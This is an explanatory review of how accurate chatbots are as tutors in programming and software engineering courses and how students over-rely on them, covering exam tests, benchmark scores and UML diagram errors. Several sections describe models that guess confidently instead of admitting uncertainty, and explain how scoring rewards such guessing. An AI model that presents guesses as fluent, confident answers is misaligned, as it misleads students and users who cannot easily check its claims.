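# Chatbots as tutors in programming and software engineering courses: how accurate they are and how students over-rely on them

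## What students ask chatbots, and what counts as a reliable answer

Students in programming and software engineering courses ask general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini many of their questions. Each chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text or code in reply to a prompt. These chatbots can explain a concept, write a function, draw a diagram, write tests or assess the quality of someone's code. Researchers have mostly studied how often the answers are right and what happens to students who depend on them. Wrong answers can mislead students, but even correct answers can replace the practice that the course is meant to provide, which will remain a problem as the models improve.

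### What students ask

Most of what beginners ask concerns code that doesn't work. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective*, gave students in a first-year Python course at a Japanese university access to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They sorted 1,290 prompts that 71 of the students wrote while working on exercises. Debugging accounted for 67.0% of the prompts. Students asked what an error message meant, pasted in broken code for repair, or asked whether their code was right. In another 16.8%, they asked how to implement something or asked for the code itself, and in 14.6% they asked about concepts, examples or the meaning of the task. Only 1.6% were requests to explain or improve working code. Just over half of the sessions had a single prompt. Homework may well look different, since these were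 class exercises with instructors available. The sample also leaves out students who wrote fewer than five prompts.

Neagu, Messer and colleagues (2026), in *How Do I ...?*, compared 943 questions from engineering students doing ungraded self-study in the UK with 5,170 from students doing graded Python assignments in a US course on AI. "How do I" questions were the most common kind in both groups. Their share was 9 to 23 percentage points higher in the graded coursework, depending on the classification scheme. Grading may not explain all of that gap, because the two groups also differed in subject and in the chatbot they used. The prompts are short and informal, such as "How do i run main.py", "parameter vs variable" and "can u do it". One scheme puts "can u do it" in the same category as "can you go through all steps of", although the first student seems to want the work done and the second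 may want to follow the steps.

### What the courses ask for

An introductory programming course mostly teaches students to write small programs. Software engineering courses also teach them to establish what a system must do (its requirements), design its structure, plan tests, keep it secure and maintainable, and work with a team and a client. In *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, a review of research up to September 2026, Mahmoud (2026) points out that generated code can be correct on its own but still be insecure, hard to maintain or wrong for the system it joins.

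Some of these tasks have one right answer, such as counting the independent paths through a function once the course has fixed the counting rule. Drawing a UML class diagram, which shows a program's classes, their attributes and the relationships between them, is more open-ended. Two good engineers given the same description of a library system will draw different diagrams, and both may be fine. Graders usually compare a student's diagram with an expert's reference solution and then have to decide which departures from it are errors.

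The same difficulty arises with code, even when a machine grades it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from a coding benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing models. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details that the task had not specified. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name failed.

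The definition of a solved task can reverse the ranking of two models. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports results from July 2026 on a benchmark that also judges design. GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the tasks under the basic standard and 15.9% once design counted, while Claude Fable 5 solved 46.5% and 29.1%. Newer models have since replaced both, but a course that teaches design has to distinguish between the two standards whichever model its students use.

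### How a language model produces an answer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains an LLM's errors through the two stages of its training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns the patterns in a very large body of text. It becomes, in effect, a probability distribution over possible text, and it answers a prompt by generating a likely continuation piece by piece. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model so that its answers are more useful and contain fewer errors.

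Pretraining works very well for regular patterns, such as spelling or Python's grammar, but badly for arbitrary facts. A birthday follows no rule, so a model that has seen a person's birthday at most once can learn what birthdays look like without learning that date. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should produce false birthdays at least 20% of the time. They also prove that generating valid statements is at least as hard as sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Under their assumptions, a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on that sorting task.

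A chatbot's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones because the same process produces both the wording and the content, and wording is easier to learn. For example, a call to a nonexistent library function can look exactly like a call to a real one.

Post-training reduces such errors but, on this account, also rewards guessing. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank, a guess earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when *p* was above one half. Kalai and colleagues found that most influential benchmarks use the first kind of scoring. The human ratings that guide post-training also encourage guessing, because raters often prefer a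 confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

### Chatbots, course assistants and coding agents

A general-purpose chatbot has no information about what a course has covered or what an exercise is for unless the student supplies it. If the student asks for a full solution, the chatbot will normally give one.

A course assistant is an LLM tool that a teacher or university has set up for one course, usually with instructions to give hints and hold back full solutions. It may use the same model as a general-purpose chatbot. For example, *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez, 2025) describes a prompt that made OpenAI's models put any corrected code under its own heading, so that ordinary software could remove it before a student saw the reply.

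A coding agent is an LLM system that edits files, runs programs and tests, and corrects its own work over many steps. A student using a chatbot has to copy the code, run it and report any error message back, whereas an agent does this itself and the student may see only the finished result. Some courses already use agents. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (2026) covers 23 courses, nine of which publicly named their AI tools, most often Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

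### Four meanings of "reliable"

When people call a chatbot reliable, they usually mean that it is accurate. Accuracy is the share of its answers that graders mark correct or that pass tests, and it can change a good deal with the model, the set of tasks or the grading rule.

Consistency is how far the answers agree when someone asks the same question several times. Chance normally plays a part in how an LLM picks its next words, so repeated answers vary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of one of the paper's authors on three occasions and got three different dates, all wrong. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. (There is one.)

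*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports that models with almost the same accuracy over ten repetitions differed widely in how often they gave the same answer to a given question. This matters to students who check an answer by asking again. A model with 80% accuracy might get the same 20% of questions wrong every time, so asking again would repeat the error. Or it might have a 20% chance of getting any question wrong, so a second answer would often differ from a wrong first answer and alert the student to a problem.

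Studies differ on how much an LLM's results vary between runs. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites earlier experiments with five LLMs in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, even under settings meant to remove randomness. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 did the same test-writing task three times and succeeded close to 96% of the time in each run. The overall success rate was stable, but GPT-5 produced the same number of valid tests in every run for only 33 of the 43 requirements.

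A third sense of reliability is whether the chatbot says "I don't know" when it should. This seems at least partly improvable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses a proof that no LLM can avoid false statements on every possible input, but also evidence that larger models contain usable signals of their own uncertainty. Developers have also made progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 4.2% for that model on an internal benchmark for false statements, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

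The last sense is suitability for teaching, which even a correct answer can lack. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez want feedback on a student's program to guide the student towards the solution without containing it. The feedback need not mention every error, since a human teacher usually works through them a few at a time, but it must not report errors that aren't there.

In one study, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, was tested on first-year students' exam answers to five Python problems. Between 94% and 100% of its corrected programs passed the tests, depending on the problem, but its feedback was much less reliable. About half of its comments on faulty programs raised points unrelated to why the program failed, and many of those points were false. Multiplying the two rates suggests that between 20% and 42% of the comments, depending on the problem, described at least one error that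 did not exist. On one problem, the model also judged about three quarters of the correct programs to be wrong. Current models would surely do better, but it is still worth measuring how well they explain students' mistakes separately from how well they solve problems.

### Two ways to rely too much

One form of over-reliance is accepting a chatbot's answer without adequate checking, which means testing the answer against the task, the code, a tool or one's own reasoning before using it. For example, a student might paste a description of an online shop into a chatbot and get back a class diagram in which each order can belong to several customers, although in the description each order belongs to only one. The student then hands in the diagram without comparing it with the description and misses the mistake.

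Students sometimes miss such errors even when they look for them. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez showed 11 first-year students feedback from GPT-4 Turbo and asked whether it was correct. Three of nine responses accepted false feedback on one program, and six of ten did so on another. Five of ten responses rejected good feedback on a third program. The sample is tiny, but these students knew they were there to judge the feedback. Mahmoud points out that fluent output can be most persuasive to the learners who know the least and so are least able to challenge it.

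The other habit is using answers in place of practice the student needs. For example, a student asks for a program that sorts a file of records and hands in the result. The program is correct and passes every test, but the student could not have written it and could not change it if the file format changed. Checking the output more carefully would not have given the student that ability.

Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, studied 18 pairs of students in an elective course at a Latin American university. The students, most of them near graduation, had one week to build a complete application with coding agents. Of the 33 who answered a survey afterwards, most said they could not explain the code to a colleague or modify it without the agent. Only 36% believed they could judge whether generated code was correct. These are students' own estimates of their abilities,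 and the assignment required at least 100,000 lines of code, which made reading it all almost impossible. Still, the course had taught them to specify and review an agent's work.

A better model makes fewer mistakes for the student with the shop diagram to miss. It does not help the student with the sorting program, and may make that student's habit more tempting. Homework grades will not distinguish the two cases. In the course that Ma and colleagues studied, students could resubmit as often as they liked and eventually solved 98% of the tasks they attempted, whatever pattern their questions to the chatbot followed.

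### From ChatGPT to coding agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023 (Kaliaperumal, 2026, *From BERT to Frontier Agents*). Chatbots could then write short programs but could do little with large existing ones. *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced a test of how well models work with large existing programs. A model receives the code of a real project and a problem report from GitHub, the site where developers share code, and must change the code so that it passes tests the model has not seen. The best model in October 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

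OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) later presented 500 of these problems that professional developers had screened for fairness. In the table below, the GPT-4o score comes from OpenAI and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet score from Kaliaperumal. The rest come from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which ran every model with the same simple set of tools.

| Model | Released | SWE-bench Verified |
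|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 33.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 49% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.0% |

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark after finding serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited. Those flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full set. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from its training. Scores well above 84% are therefore probably due in part to models having seen the material before. Vals AI has since retired the benchmark because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score. Models have continued to improve on newer tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, OpenAI reports 37.3% for GPT-5.6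 Sol and 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, its successor later in 2026.

Studies of students use models from well before these dates. A 2025 paper by Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez studied GPT-4 Turbo and the even older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2026 paper by Ma and colleagues studied GPT-4o, which solved a third of a set of problems that Claude Opus 5 now solves almost completely. The model a study tested is therefore a better guide to any claim about accuracy than the year the study was published.

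## Programming exercises and concept questions: accuracy from 2022 to 2026

In 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered a little over half of a broad set of undergraduate computing questions. In 2026, five chatbots that students could use for free scored between 89% and 94% on the exam of a first-year Java course. The questions and graders differed, so the gap is only a rough measure of progress. But newer models have also done much better than older ones on identical questions, and their remaining mistakes are somewhat different.

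### How researchers measure accuracy

Researchers usually take questions from past assignments or exams, paste them into a chatbot and grade the replies. The choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *The AI Companion in Education*, He, Aliasgari and colleagues (2024) left simple concept questions out of their test of ChatGPT because it rarely had trouble with them, and wrote harder project tasks instead. They graded the replies on correctness, usefulness, clarity, coherence and completeness. ChatGPT would presumably score higher on an ordinary problem sheet than on these tasks.

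Because a chatbot's answers can vary, some researchers ask each question several times. Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 200 questions from Tel Aviv University exams, with five runs per question. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o was right 56.7% of the time and Claude 61.5%, where random guessing would have given 28%. Counting a question as solved only if at least three of the five answers were right raised these figures by two points or less. Claude was more consistent, usually getting a question right in all five runs or wrong in all five. Both models date from the summer of 2024, so these scores do not reflect the current level.

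### ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Pass An Introductory Level Functional Language Programming Course?*, gave ChatGPT all the homework and exams from a second-year course in OCaml, a language in which programs consist mainly of functions. An automatic grader marked the 31 homework problems, with scores averaged over five attempts, and teaching assistants marked the exams by the same rubric they had used for students. ChatGPT got full marks on 16 of the homework problems and zero on nine, mostly for code that did not compile. OCaml checks that every value has the right type before it runs a program, and ChatGPT often got the types wrong. On the final exam, it earned about 85% of the points for completing code but 34% for concept questions.

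ChatGPT ranked 220th out of 314 students when working alone, and reached 155th only after the researchers gave it hints, reworded questions, worked examples or test cases for the answers that had lost marks. The headline result pairs the rank of 155th with a grade of B- (67%), but these two figures seem to describe different runs. Weighting the published scores the way the course does gives about 66% without this help and 80% with it, so the B- probably belongs with 220th place. A student at home could not easily have repeated the better result, because the researchers already knew which answers were wrong.

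The much-quoted 2023 finding that ChatGPT got 52% of programming questions wrong comes from *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023). The study put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Two of the researchers checked the answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answer and documentation, and counted an answer as wrong if it had at least one error of fact, concept, code or terminology. This is a much stricter standard than an automatic grader applies, since an answer with working code and one misused term would fail. Among the faulty answers, 54% reflected some misreading of the question and 28% contained bad code. Most of the code errors were wrong logic, or calls to library functions that did not exist or did not do what the answer said,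 and hardly any were syntax errors.

ChatGPT did better on the most viewed questions (55% of answers free of errors) than on the least viewed (42%), and better on questions from before its release (53%) than on later ones (42%). Most beginners' exercises are closer to the old and popular questions, so even in 2023 the 52% was probably too high for a first-year student's questions. The errors were still hard to spot. Kabir and colleagues also asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to judge a few of the answers. The programmers overlooked the false information 39% of the time, even though they could search the web and run the code.

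*ChatGPT in the Classroom* (Joshi, Ataullah and colleagues, 2023) tested the same version of ChatGPT on 645 questions from exams at American universities, an Indian entrance exam for graduate engineering programmes, and LeetCode, a site where people practise for coding interviews. ChatGPT got 56.9% right overall, ranging from 33% on databases to 70% on data structures and algorithms. That total counts partially correct answers as wrong, and counting them as right would raise it to 68%. On questions with several correct options, most of ChatGPT's wrong answers gave a correct explanation but picked the wrong options.

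On LeetCode, ChatGPT solved 54% of one group of problems and 93% of another. Joshi and colleagues attribute the higher score to a sentence they added to the prompt for the second group, telling ChatGPT that it was a student preparing for interviews. But the second group was also a well-known list of popular interview problems with solutions all over the internet, so ChatGPT's familiarity with them could explain the difference just as well.

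In *Benefits and Risks of Using ChatGPT as a Support Tool for Teaching*, Aragonés-Soria, Kotovich and colleagues (2024) tested how far through a degree ChatGPT 3.5 could help a student. They asked it each question three times and rated its answers correct, incomplete or incorrect. At first-year level, they asked for Python code for 26 standard sorting algorithms and data structures. They rated 82% of the programs correct, 18% incomplete (with small, easily fixed errors) and none incorrect.

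The task for students finishing a bachelor's degree was to write Java code for six design patterns, which are standard ways of arranging classes to solve a recurring problem. Most of ChatGPT's answers were technically correct, but none of the code was ready to use. Of the first versions, 89% ran after small changes, mainly splitting one long file into several, and 11% did not run at all. The code was also full of "code smells", signs of poor design that make a program hard to maintain. ChatGPT could sometimes fix these on request, but 35% of the revised programs did not run. At master's level the subject was quantum computing, and ChatGPT often failed even on simple problems with one or two quantum bits.

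Aragonés-Soria and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gets much worse as the subject becomes more specialised. That is probably true of GPT-3.5, but the more advanced code also had to meet a stricter standard. A beginner's program counted as correct if it implemented the right algorithm and ran, while the design-pattern code also had to be well built. A first-year sorting program might have looked worse too if someone had graded its design.

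### Tests of whole courses in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence of improvement comes from the University of Tartu in Estonia. In *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, Lepp and Kaimre (2026) gave five chatbots the two programming tests and the exam from a first-year Java course, a year after giving the same tasks to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. They pasted in each task in Estonian and marked the first reply as they would a student's work. They used three versions of each programming test and ten exam questions on each topic. The table gives average points.

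| | Test 1 (of 16) | Test 2 (of 16) | Exam (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 evaluation | 14.65 | 12.13 | 23.82 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 15.75 | 15 | 31.01 |
| Copilot, 2025 evaluation | 15.85 | 14.87 | 27.13 |
| M365 Copilot | 10.67 | 16 | 29.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 10.67 | 30.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 30.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.75 | 15.67 | 29.5 |
| Students | 14.61 | 13.39 | 26.9 |

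ChatGPT's share of the exam points rose from 72% to 94% in a year. Copilot and Claude each scored 10.67 because one of their programs did not compile, and this course gives zero for such programs. Copilot had got some quotation marks wrong. Claude had left out an import line, and its program would otherwise have earned full marks. On the first test, low marks pulled the student average down to 14.61, but the median was 15.7, so ChatGPT's 15.75 was about what a typical student got.

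Chen, Eggl and colleagues (2026), in *WIP: Low Effort, High Grades?*, imitated a student who wants a good grade without doing the work. They gave 24 assignments from three engineering courses to six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and submitted the replies with as little editing as possible. All six models got 100% on the beginners' programming tasks and at least 96% on long questions about designing algorithms. On short questions about numerical concepts, they scored between 87% and 97%. A teaching assistant graded those answers alongside students' work without knowing which were which. There were only four programming tasks, so 100% is not a precise estimate. One of the six models was GPT-4o, released in 2024, which suggests that chatbots have been able to solve exercises of this kind since then.

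Models have also improved at answering concept questions about software engineering. In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro generally outscored the older GPT-4 Turbo, often by ten points or more.

Models also do much better with a second try. In *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026), Claude solved 96.5% of 200 easy Python problems on the first attempt and all of them after correcting its own failures. On 150 harder contest problems, it went from 69% to 96%. Christian Kästner, who teaches software engineering, reported that coding agents could do all of his assignments, and part of the reason may be that agents make such corrections without being asked.

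There is less evidence on coursework that runs from design through to testing. *Benchmarking AI Tools for Software Engineering Education*, an experience report for the 2026 meeting of SIGCSE, a computing education conference, covers GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5, GitHub Copilot and several more specialised tools. Five evaluators gave the tools standard prompts and recorded the time and number of prompts each task took, how much they had to correct, how often a tool made something up, and whether its files fitted together. The tools were quick at routine code and at sketching UML diagrams, but had more trouble with complex prompts, writing thorough tests and keeping several files consistent. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 were all well over a year old by the conference, so teachers would have to repeat the evaluation before assuming that current models share these weaknesses.

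### What still goes wrong

On the Tartu exam, the chatbots had more trouble with Java's rules than with Java programs. Many of their mistakes concerned interfaces, which list methods that a class must provide, and abstract classes, which can leave some methods for other classes to fill in. All five chatbots wrongly answered that an interface cannot contain constants, and three wrongly answered that an abstract class must itself implement every method of its interface. The chatbots also did badly on questions that required matching code to a picture.

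For a student, these errors are worse than the two programs that scored zero. A missing import produces an error message as soon as the student tries to run the program, but nothing warns them that a rule about interfaces is false, and they may well rely on it in the exam.

Chatbots make some mistakes because a course departs from the usual convention. The OCaml course that Geng and colleagues studied had an exercise on Church numerals, which represent a number *n* as a function that applies another function *n* times. A Church numeral normally takes the function to apply as its first input and a starting value as its second. The course swapped these inputs, and the exercise said so in its definition, but ChatGPT used the usual order and scored zero. When the researchers changed only the name, from "Church" to "Charles", ChatGPT followed the exercise's definition.

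Newer models have made similar mistakes. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ran six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, on 865 programming tasks and examined the 114 that all six failed. One task was to determine whether a string of square brackets contained a nested pair under certain conditions. All the models treated it as the textbook problem of checking whether brackets balance. On three of the four benchmarks, the complexity of the correct solution did little to explain which tasks the models failed. A classic exercise with one detail changed may therefore be harder for a chatbot than a longer exercise, although models released since then may handle such details better.

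In other cases, the course's expectation is only implied. In the second Tartu test, some methods should have been private because they were meant for use only inside their own class. ChatGPT made them public in all three versions, as it had the year before, and lost one point each time. A chatbot given only the task has to infer expectations that students learn in lectures.

Chatbots also use material that the course has not taught. Students at Tartu learn to sort objects by giving their class a comparison method and then calling a standard sorting function. All five chatbots instead used a more compact technique from outside the core course materials. Several also computed averages or grouped data with a chain of operations on a single line, which few beginners could read. Lepp and Kaimre did not count any of this as an error, and a professional might prefer it. But the student gets a correct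 program without practising what the lesson taught, and may be unable to explain it. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, list misuse of methods from outside the course as a common error in answers to concept questions.

Accuracy also depends on the question being clear. Both 2026 course tests used complete tasks that a teacher had written, but students often send much less, such as the "can u do it" that Neagu and colleagues recorded. Joshi and colleagues found that ChatGPT answered one question about a short piece of image-processing code correctly only after they told it the question's subject. Neither course test measured how well chatbots repair a student's own broken program, although debugging made up two thirds of the prompts in the Japanese course that Ma and colleagues studied. The high scores on complete tasks are therefore probably an upper limit on accuracy in everyday use.

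A stronger model does not always interpret a vague task as the teacher intended. Sharifloo and colleagues describe a task that involved going through all the addresses in a computer network. Claude Sonnet 4 followed sensible practice by skipping two addresses that networks normally reserve for special purposes, and it failed the test. Llama-3.3-70B, a weaker model overall, passed because it went through every address, as the prompt literally asked. Something similar could easily happen in a course, where an exercise often leaves out a complication on purpose because students will meet it later.

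### How often models guess

Even a very accurate chatbot will sometimes get a question it cannot answer, and it can then either admit this or guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a benchmark of factual recall. The first version, *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions in six domains, including software engineering. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy when it made the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026).

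The firm calls its measure the "hallucination rate". It takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and works out the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the list, 4% at high effort. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly, so 59% does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong more than half the time. If a model answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean about 24 wrong answers among the remaining 40. A rate of 4% would mean one or two, with the rest unanswered or only partly answered.

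A more accurate model can also give more wrong answers if it leaves fewer questions unanswered. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong. A student who always checks answers afterwards might prefer Claude Fable 5.1, but Gemini 4 Carbon would be much safer for a student who never does.

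These questions were chosen so that even the best models miss many of them, and most first-year material is far better known. A student is more likely to get a guess when asking about a little-used library or a recent change to a language. Kabir and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT was weakest on similar questions, those that were rarely viewed or newly posted.

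## UML diagrams: which parts chatbots get wrong

In UML class diagrams, chatbots are usually better at identifying the classes in an exercise than the relationships between them. A wrong relationship is easy to miss because the diagram looks as tidy as a correct one.

### How to read a class diagram

In a class diagram of a mail-order company's ordering software, a class is a box that stands for one kind of thing the software keeps track of, such as customers, orders or products. Its attributes are the data kept about each thing of that kind, such as a customer's name and address. A class can also have operations, such as cancelling an order.

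An association is a line between two classes whose objects are related. The multiplicity at each end shows how many objects of that class can be linked to one object of the other class. A line from Customer to Order with "1" at the Customer end and "0..*" at the Order end means that each order belongs to exactly one customer and a customer can have any number of orders, including none.

Inheritance means that one class is a special kind of another. If a company gives its best customers extra rights, GoldCustomer can inherit the name and address from Customer instead of defining them again. Aggregation and composition both connect a whole to its parts. In a composition, the parts cannot outlive the whole. For example, an order consists of order lines, each with a product and a quantity, and deleting the order deletes its lines. Aggregation doesn't have this restriction, so the products in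 a catalogue still exist if the company withdraws the catalogue.

In most of the research, the chatbot writes the diagram as text in a notation called PlantUML, and a separate program draws the boxes and lines. The main part of the text for this example could look like this:

```
class Customer {
  name : String
  address : String
}
class OrderLine {
  quantity : int
}
Customer <|-- GoldCustomer
Customer "1" -- "0..*" Order
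Order "1" *-- "1..*" OrderLine
OrderLine "0..*" -- "1" Product
Catalogue o-- Product
```

The symbol `<|--` stands for inheritance, `*--` for composition and `o--` for aggregation. To produce a diagram, the chatbot has to decide which nouns in the description should become classes, give the classes attributes, connect them, choose the multiplicities and write it all in the right symbols. The drawing program checks only the syntax. If the chatbot swapped the "1" and the "0..*" between Customer and Order, the program would still draw the diagram, with the same mistake as in the earlier online-shop example.

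Chatbots have had little trouble with UML syntax for some time. In *Behavioral Augmentation of UML Class Diagrams*, Rouabhia and Hadjadj (2025) had nine models from 2024 and 2025 add operations to a diagram of a waste-recycling system. All nine produced valid PlantUML, but the study did not test whether they added the right operations.

### The movie shop

*Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) studies how DeepSeek-R1 solves exercises of this kind. The model, from January 2025, writes out its reasoning before it answers, so readers can see where an error first appears. One exercise asks for a system for a movie shop where customers browse a catalogue and buy movies, and subscribers can also rent them with a rechargeable card. The description ends: "When a movie is not available it is ordered."

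DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included two proposed classes, Supplier and RestockOrder, in case the shop had to reorder the movie from a supplier. Rahmanian and colleagues use this as their example of an unsupported class. They require every class, attribute and relationship to have explicit support in the exercise, and no supplier appears in this one.

RestockOrder, at least, is easy to defend. Earlier in the description, the system saves a buyer's details in the order for the movie. An order the shop places for new stock has no such buyer, so a designer who wants to record both kinds might use two classes. Supplier is harder to justify, because the shop could record what it has ordered without storing anything else about the company that delivers it. The sentence also doesn't make clear whether the shop restocks the movie for everyone or orders a copy for one customer. An engineer on a real project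 would ask the client, and a student could write down an assumption.

Grading against a single reference solution doesn't allow for this discussion. If the teacher's diagram has no RestockOrder class, a student who includes one loses marks for an extra class, though another teacher's reference might well include it. *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs* (Liang, Liang and Wang, 2026) compared chatbots' diagrams with expert diagrams that contain some classes the requirements never state, such as an administrator. A model loses credit there for leaving such a class out. A diagram with only the stated classes could therefore score well under one study's rules and badly under the other's.

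Giannouris and Ananiadou (2025) describe a similar case in *NOMAD*, from an exercise about different types of robot. Their system gave each robot an attribute with a fixed list of types, while the reference solution had a separate subclass for each type. The list is simpler if the types differ only in name, and the subclasses are better if each type has its own data or behaviour. The researchers consider the list a reasonable reading of an ambiguous description, but their scoring counted it as an error.

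Weighing such options is much of what a modelling exercise is for, and a student who hands in the chatbot's diagram skips it.

### Eleven kinds of error

Rahmanian and colleagues used 20 exercises that De Bari and colleagues had collected for a 2024 study, whose reference solutions each had 5 to 11 classes. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on each exercise three times, each with a different amount of randomness. Annotators compared the exercise, the reasoning and the final PlantUML text by hand for all 60 runs. They sorted the errors into eleven types and grouped these into three dimensions by where the error arose.

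| Where the error arises | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From exercise to reasoning (30.9% of errors) | Unsupported entity | A Supplier class for the movie shop |
| | Unsupported relation | A composition between a project and the requirements it merely uses |
| | Over-specific detail | A date of birth, where the exercise has only "new patient information" |
| | Missed requirement | No Column class for a table with rows and columns |
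| From reasoning to PlantUML (48.2%) | Dropped step | An account number that appears in the plan but not in the code |
| | Fabricated code | A link between factory and machines that was not in the plan |
| | Contradiction | A multiplicity of "many" in the plan and "1" in the code |
| | Structural mismatch | A StockItem class in the plan that becomes a few attributes of Movie |
| Within the reasoning (20.9%) | Speculative branch | Repeated changes of mind about whether to include a Factory class |
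| | Goal drift | Attention to the look of the diagram instead of its content |
| | Tool misuse | The aggregation symbol for an intended composition |

Nearly half of the errors thus arose while DeepSeek-R1 was turning its plan into code. Contradictions alone made up 20.0% of all errors. The published averages work out to about seven errors per run, but a student would find fewer in the finished diagram because some appear only in the model's reasoning. The count can even rise when the diagram improves. If the model plans an unnecessary class and then leaves it out of the code, that could count as two errors, an unsupported entity and a dropped step.

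The errors of the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, run once on each of the 20 exercises, were distributed very differently. Only 5.8% arose between reasoning and code, while 56.7% arose between exercise and reasoning and 37.5% within the reasoning. The counts behind these percentages imply about five errors per run. Errors in turning the plan into code fell from more than three per run to about one in every three runs. All other errors combined rose slightly, from under four per run to about five, though twenty runs are too few to be sure of that rise. The results still suggest that errors in turning a plan into code may disappear in better models long before errors from reading things into the exercise do.

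Chatbots seem more likely to add unstated details when an exercise is short. In the DeepSeek-R1 runs, longer descriptions were associated with somewhat fewer errors (a correlation of −0.33), perhaps because they left less to fill in. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs*, a 2026 literature review, reports a similar pattern in an older model, GPT-3.5, which tended to add details when it drew sequence diagrams (diagrams of the messages that objects exchange) from short, simple user stories.

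### Relationships are the weakest part

Researchers usually score a diagram by comparing its elements with those of the reference solution. Precision is the share of the chatbot's elements that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's elements that the chatbot found. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference diagram for the movie shop has eight classes, and a chatbot draws seven of them plus Supplier and RestockOrder. Its precision is 7/9, or 78%, its recall is 7/8, or 88%, and its F1 is 82%. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so a chatbot cannot get a good score by turning every noun into a class. If the grader accepted the two extra classes, precision would rise to 100% and F1 to 93%.

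The table shows F1 scores, in percent, from three studies that gave models fairly plain instructions. The studies used different exercises and matching rules, so scores can be compared within a row but not between studies.

| Study | Model | Classes | Attributes | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giannouris and Ananiadou | GPT-4o | 81.9 | 70.8 | 46.2 |
| Rahmanian and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 84.1 | 84.8 | 67.5 |
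| Rahmanian and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 86.5 | 93.9 | 70.4 |
| Rahmanian and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 89.7 | 85.0 | 82.0 |
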